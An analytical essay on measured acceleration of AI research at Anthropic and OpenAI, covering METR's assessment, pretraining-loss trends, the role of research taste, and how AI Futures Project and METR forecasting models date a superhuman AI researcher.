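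METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

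METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR considered the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors had contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

Readers cannot check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

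In an earlier disclosure, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions were defensible, but readers would come away with rather different impressions depending on which one the company let them see.

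### What a doubling implies about researchers

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed at which researchers work. Ajeya Cotra explains why in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing and because researchers find methods that use computing more efficiently. Suppose computing grows at a rate *c* and efficiency at a rate *s*, for a combined rate of *c* + *s*. To double the combined rate while *c* stays the same, efficiency has to grow at *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as fast as before. Efficiency would have to grow 2.5 times as fast if computing used to contribute half as much as efficiency, and 3 times as fast if they contributed equally.

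Finding better methods also takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computing, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double progress in methods and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and estimates that a speed-up of roughly ten times is needed, though she considers this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But in May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

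Even a tenfold speed-up would not show that models have research taste. Researchers would work ten times as fast if AI instantly did 90% of their former work and they spent as long as ever on the other 10%, which could include every decision about which problems to study. The speed-up would show only that AI helps with more than a small part of the job. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double their speed.

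Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies a similar argument to the amount of code that Anthropic produces. He argues that if other work strictly limits how much code people can use, faster coding alone can raise output only so far, and a larger rise suggests that the other work has sped up too. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One reader replied that easier coding can let people test more product ideas while finding good ones only about as often as before, in which case the extra code would be weak evidence of progress.

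### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has also published the pretraining losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss is the same average of −log *p* that training on text prediction reduces, but calculated on text the model has not seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports these losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argues that this simple measure underlies most of the progress in AI.

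According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The earlier rate raises the typical probability of the right token by about 2% a year, and the later rate by about 17%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

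Part of the contrast may come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.90 per token, so its total loss is 90. If a newer model divides the same passage into 90 longer tokens and predicts it equally well, its average loss is 1.00. Without a correction, this change would hide some of the early progress and make the later fall look steeper by comparison. The sample of code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

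Anthropic's data make a pure artefact less likely. On 4 December its chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

For almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed while their capabilities improved enormously, so most of that progress came from later training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with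 equally good base models, scores still rose over time, about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

These scores come from benchmarks, so they mostly measure execution. The major mathematical results of 2026 came only after the loss had begun to fall quickly. They may be due as much to better text prediction as to practice, or they may have needed both, since a stronger base model gives reinforcement learning more to build on. Comparing finished models from different years cannot show which explanation is right.

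### New ideas, more experiments or more computing

A company can speed up its progress by training on more computers, running more experiments or having better ideas. Larger training runs seem to explain the least of Anthropic's acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by 机器之心, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each to train, and often far fewer. His figure leaves out the experiments before each final run, which can also use a great deal of computing.

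In August, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its research organisation was also using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But OpenAI's supply of computing had grown too, so the agents do not account for all of the increase in experiments.

More experiments can speed up progress even if nobody gets better at choosing them. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 changes to its training method a month and adopts 20. If agents let it test 2,000 equally promising changes, it will adopt 40, as the equal-odds rule predicts. It could also adopt 40 by testing 1,000 better changes. Progress doubles in both cases, but only the second requires better ideas or taste.

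Laboratories could distinguish the two cases by publishing the share of tested changes that they adopt and the average gain from each. They could separate the effect of methods from that of computing power by training one model with last year's method and this year's computing power, and another with this year's method and last year's computing power. To isolate what AI contributes, a company could randomly give some teams agents that only carry out instructions and other teams agents that also propose experiments. If the second group found better methods with the same computing power, the agents' proposals would have some value. Comparing teams without random assignment would be less informative, because the best researchers may also use agents the most.

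### Research directions proposed by models

The most direct evidence of research ability inside a laboratory would be a research direction that a model proposed and the company then adopted. A convincing case would include a dated record of the proposal and of what people had told the model beforehand, since a researcher's prompt may already contain most of the idea. OpenAI's September report describes many ways agents help with research but gives no such example.

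The agents in Anthropic's alignment studies came fairly close, because they devised methods that the company tried on its production models. But people chose the problems, so the agents were attempting the third of the five levels, inventing methods.

Pachocki wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably start coming in rapid succession as soon as 2027, as they recently had in mathematics. This suggests he did not think it had happened yet, although OpenAI's loss was already falling quickly. The acceleration so far may have come from many smaller improvements, whether people or models thought of them.

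The lack of public examples is weak evidence that there are none. If a model did propose an important new training method, the company would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, and Anthropic said it was redacting this kind of information. An evaluator with access could partly get around this secrecy by taking a random sample of the changes a laboratory adopted, tracing who first proposed each one, and publishing only the proportion that came from models.

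## How forecasts of automated AI research depend on the answer

Forecasting when AI will automate AI research requires an assumption about how quickly models' research ability improves. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts. In *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027. The group's forecasting model includes a number for research taste, so we can see how much the dates depend on whether the research hypothesis is right.

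### Coding and taste in the AI Futures model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats coding and research taste as separate skills. AI first improves at coding until it can replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone called the automated coder. Its research taste then improves until it matches the best human researcher's. At that point, the company no longer needs human researchers, a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. After that, each improvement may speed up the next.

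In simplified form, the model calculates

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimenting the company can do, which depends on its coding labour and computing power. Taste is the value the company gets from each experiment, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling throughput.

The model represents differences between people by setting taste at 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. That percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The group has a survey that bears on whether this pattern is realistic, but it covers only 12 people, which is very little evidence for such an important number.

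An AI climbs this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time its effective compute doubles. Effective compute is the amount of computing that today's training methods would need to produce an equally capable model. Since each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, every doubling of effective compute raises taste by the same percentage. The group estimated how fast taste rises from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, so the forecast assumes that taste improves much as other skills have. If the execution hypothesis is right, taste will improve much more slowly, and the superhuman AI researcher could arrive long after the automated coder.

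In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised these numbers in light of a forthcoming test of taste by P-Zero Research. Eli Lifland raised his estimate of the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the rate at which AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3. Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, already used a rate of 3. Early results from the test suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable results.

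### Whether better taste speeds itself up

An AI with better taste finds better training methods, which produce an AI with still better taste. But good ideas become harder to find. In the December version's median case, taste doubles when methods become 16 times as efficient, but the next percentage gain in efficiency takes about 2.4 times as much research effort. Progress therefore slows to about 83% of its earlier rate (2 ÷ 2.4), and the next doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last.

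In 38% of the group's simulations, taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, even without better coding or more computing power. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

Forecasts are sensitive to the assumed rate at which taste improves with effective compute. If taste improved half as fast as in the median case, each doubling would take about 2.9 times as long as the one before. If it improved twice as fast, each would take about 0.8 times as long. Nobody has measured this rate on open-ended research.

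### Averaging taste across a laboratory

In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, questioned the use of an average in a comment on the December post, because the best researchers also set directions for other people. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, three researchers with a taste of 3.7 would supply only about 1% of the total taste, but they probably matter much more if they decide what the other 997 work on.

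A member of the team replied that the team had meant to replace the average with another formula but had run out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much computing power each person and AI controls. The model also leaves out ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

Kwa was also unsure whether the scale makes sense far beyond the human range. He calculated that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good as a median researcher's. The model eventually limits taste, but nobody knows whether ideas that good exist.

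Because of these choices, the model does not represent opening a field separately. It represents a researcher who gives a whole discipline new questions only as someone who gets more value from each experiment.

### A worked example of a bottleneck

Suppose people take 100 days to finish a research project, spending 70 on execution and 30 on choosing directions. If AI makes execution 50 times as fast, the project takes 70 ÷ 50 + 30 = 31.4 days, so research goes about 3.2 times as fast. If AI also makes choosing directions twice as fast, the project takes 1.4 + 15 = 16.4 days, so research goes about 6.1 times as fast.

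Doubling the speed of choosing by itself would have saved only 15 of the 100 days. The same change speeds up research far more once execution is fast, because choosing then takes up nearly all the remaining time. If choosing stayed at its original speed, even instant execution would make research at most 3.3 times as fast, because choosing would still take 30 days.

The example leaves out limits on computing power. Suppose researchers spend 20 of the 70 execution days waiting for experiments to run, and faster coding doesn't shorten the wait. The project then takes 51 days (1 for the rest of execution, 20 for waiting and 30 for choosing), so it goes only about twice as fast. If choosing also becomes twice as fast, the project takes 36 days and goes 2.8 times as fast as it originally did.

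The 3.2-fold speed-up also leaves out the value of better choices. An AI might take as long as a person to choose a project but pick a much more useful one. If its projects were worth 3.7 times as much, which is the gap between top and median researchers assumed in the AI Futures model, the speed-up would become a nearly 12-fold increase in the value of research. Faster execution may also change how people choose, since a team that can test ten ideas in a day has less need to choose among them.

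### How the forecasts moved to 2027

AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought them forward because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The August update made little difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

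| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

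One new forecast extends the recent growth of research taste in a straight line and predicts a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Another keeps only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up and gives a median date of February 2027. In a typical one of these simulations, AI already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But this level of taste is a guess based on how fast Anthropic was progressing, and a company could progress just as fast through better coding or more computing power, so the new dates are not independent evidence that models have acquired research taste.

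In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra compute for experiments probably explains much of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. Companies also have good reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive.

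Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic employees' reports that AI makes them 12 times as fast. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, even a sevenfold speed-up has the same effect as having 7² = 49 times as many researchers. The company should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the staff to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumption, this implies a speed-up of 1 ÷ √0.6, or about 1.3 times. The full benefit of AI is probably larger, because the comparison is with an older model rather than with no AI, but it would have to be much larger to reach Anthropic's figure.

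### Can research accelerate without new fields?

Kwa's own forecast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), supports the view that AI research can speed up greatly without anyone founding a new field. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. In its model, AI automates a growing share *f* of research work but never all of it, which makes each researcher 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as productive, or twice as productive at 50% automation and 100 times at 99%. In most simulations, total research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

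Most of that growth comes from computing. Output is proportional to labour raised to a power that Kwa puts between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. If the power is 0.2, 100 times as much labour produces only about 2.5 times as much output (100^0.2). So a laboratory could greatly increase its output by improving known methods and running more experiments, as long as its supply of computing keeps growing.

The opposing argument is that improvements to known approaches eventually run out. Suppose current methods have 100 worthwhile improvements left. A laboratory that finds ten a year would use them up in ten years, while one that works ten times as fast would use them up in one. Without a new approach, its agents would then have little left to improve.

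Both forecasting models allow for this only gradually. The percentage growth in efficiency is proportional to

research effort ÷ *S*^β

where *S* is the efficiency of current methods and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once methods are 100 times as efficient, the same effort produces a tenth of the earlier percentage growth. Growth slows but never stops, so neither model ever reaches a point where only a new field would help.

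Kwa's model also starts from a fivefold yearly gain in efficiency, and past gains depended partly on people finding new approaches. Kwa lists four that companies have scaled up: text prediction, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and letting models reason for longer. He thinks one or two more could keep progress going. Progress would stall if computing and staff grew more slowly from about 2030, nobody made a breakthrough in model design, and laboratories found nothing new worth spending resources on. So even a forecast without a taste parameter depends on someone to keep finding new approaches.

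Reinforcement learning shows how much difference one new approach can make. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up this kind of training. They could not keep scaling it at the same pace once it used most of their training compute, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Anthropic's progress has instead sped up, which suggests that known approaches could produce more progress than he expected.

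Kokotajlo also thought current systems might lack two important abilities, learning continually from experience and learning from as little data as people need. But he considered it quite plausible that much larger versions of these systems could automate nearly all AI research without either ability, and he expected new paradigms to follow soon afterwards. His view requires known methods to keep improving models until one can open new fields, even if today's models can't. Someone who accepts the execution hypothesis would expect those improvements to stop before then.

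### Bottlenecks nobody has met yet

Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluations, expect AI to speed up narrow, checkable work such as making models more efficient. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, because the slowest parts of research will limit its overall pace.

They argue that even agents with good research judgement could run short of computing power or need data that only real-world experiments can provide. Other bottlenecks may be invisible because they aren't yet holding anyone back. For instance, it wasn't clear that good training environments were important until reinforcement learning made them useful. Similarly, few people foresaw how much energy infrastructure AI would need until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

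In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, which refutes the strongest claims that extra labour hardly helps because computing is the limit. This argument relies on METR's estimate, which Tadepalli does not take at face value. Davidson accepts that computing could become a bottleneck later, because some new methods may work only in larger models, and researchers could not find those methods without larger training runs.

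Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Kapoor and Narayanan are worried about bottlenecks that nobody can see yet, and METR's finding does little to address that concern.

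AI models already do much better on work that is easy to check than on other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take. On software tasks that take little effort and few resources to check, this length is about 20 times as long as on METR's usual tasks, while Redwood's forecaster had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is a third to half as long as on METR's. A forecast based on easily checked tasks could therefore greatly overestimate how ready models are for the rest of research. Yet the forecaster now expects faster progress this year, partly because AI has turned out to be useful at a lower level of general ability.

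### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about the next five years. All eight expected automation to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. They named reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long texts, deep reasoning and novelty as the main obstacles.

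They disagreed about how far this automation would go. The two most optimistic expected agents to write code and run experiments from a researcher's description by 2029, which could automate at least half of their own work. One of the two most pessimistic considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four expected better assistants that could not fully automate their tasks.

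The optimists' prediction about agents came true in about two years instead of five. For example, the coding agent in TasteVal carried out experiments that people and models had only described. The pessimist's limit is harder to judge. Tadepalli calculated a 1.3-fold speed-up, a 30% gain that falls within the limit, but the calculation leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed.

The interviewed researchers' shared expectation that AI would automate coding before it could generate research ideas has also held up fairly well. OpenAI's researchers still set its priorities, and in the shadow evaluations agents did much better at engineering than at judging evidence. Deep reasoning has improved faster than the interviews suggested, at least in mathematics. The interviewed researchers also thought that planning research directions takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's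 success. If so, the worked example's 30% for choosing directions may be too high as a share of time but still understate how much good choices matter.

Forecasters have recently been too cautious more often than too bold. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to 75%. But by November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. These records mostly concern the overall pace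 of progress, so they are little help in predicting when models will be able to start a new field of research.

### Which measurements would move a forecast most

In the AI Futures model, the time from the automated coder to superintelligence depends especially on how fast AI taste improves. The most useful evidence would therefore come from tests in which successive models choose research directions, using the same coding agent and computing power, and experts assess the findings. Tests like TasteVal cover part of this, but they cannot show whether judgement about experiments and judgement about directions improve together. If judgement about directions hardly improved while coding advanced, the 2027 forecasts would need to be considerably later.

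Kwa found that two other numbers most affect the date of 99% automation. One is β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The other is how much more capable AI has to become to automate the next part of the work. Kwa's dates fall after 2036 only if both are high. He suggests estimating the second by giving older models the tasks people now give newer ones, or by counting how many kinds of work AI takes over each year. Randomised trials, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would measure the current speed-up more reliably than asking employees.

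Knowing how fast Anthropic's computing for experiments has grown could settle much of the disagreement about November, but that figure is undisclosed. If this computing grew no faster than before, Tadepalli's main alternative explanation would fail. If it grew much faster, AI's contribution would be smaller than the 1.7-fold estimate, and Lifland and colleagues would have kept the wrong simulations.

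Kokotajlo also wants to know how quickly models improve as they spend longer on a task, compared with people. He said this could change his forecast a great deal in either direction. In Epoch AI's trials with the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, the models hardly improved with practice, but newer models may do better. A model that learned from months of its own experiments might develop taste in a new field even if nobody had built training exercises for that field. Forecasts based on today's training methods would then underestimate the pace of progress.
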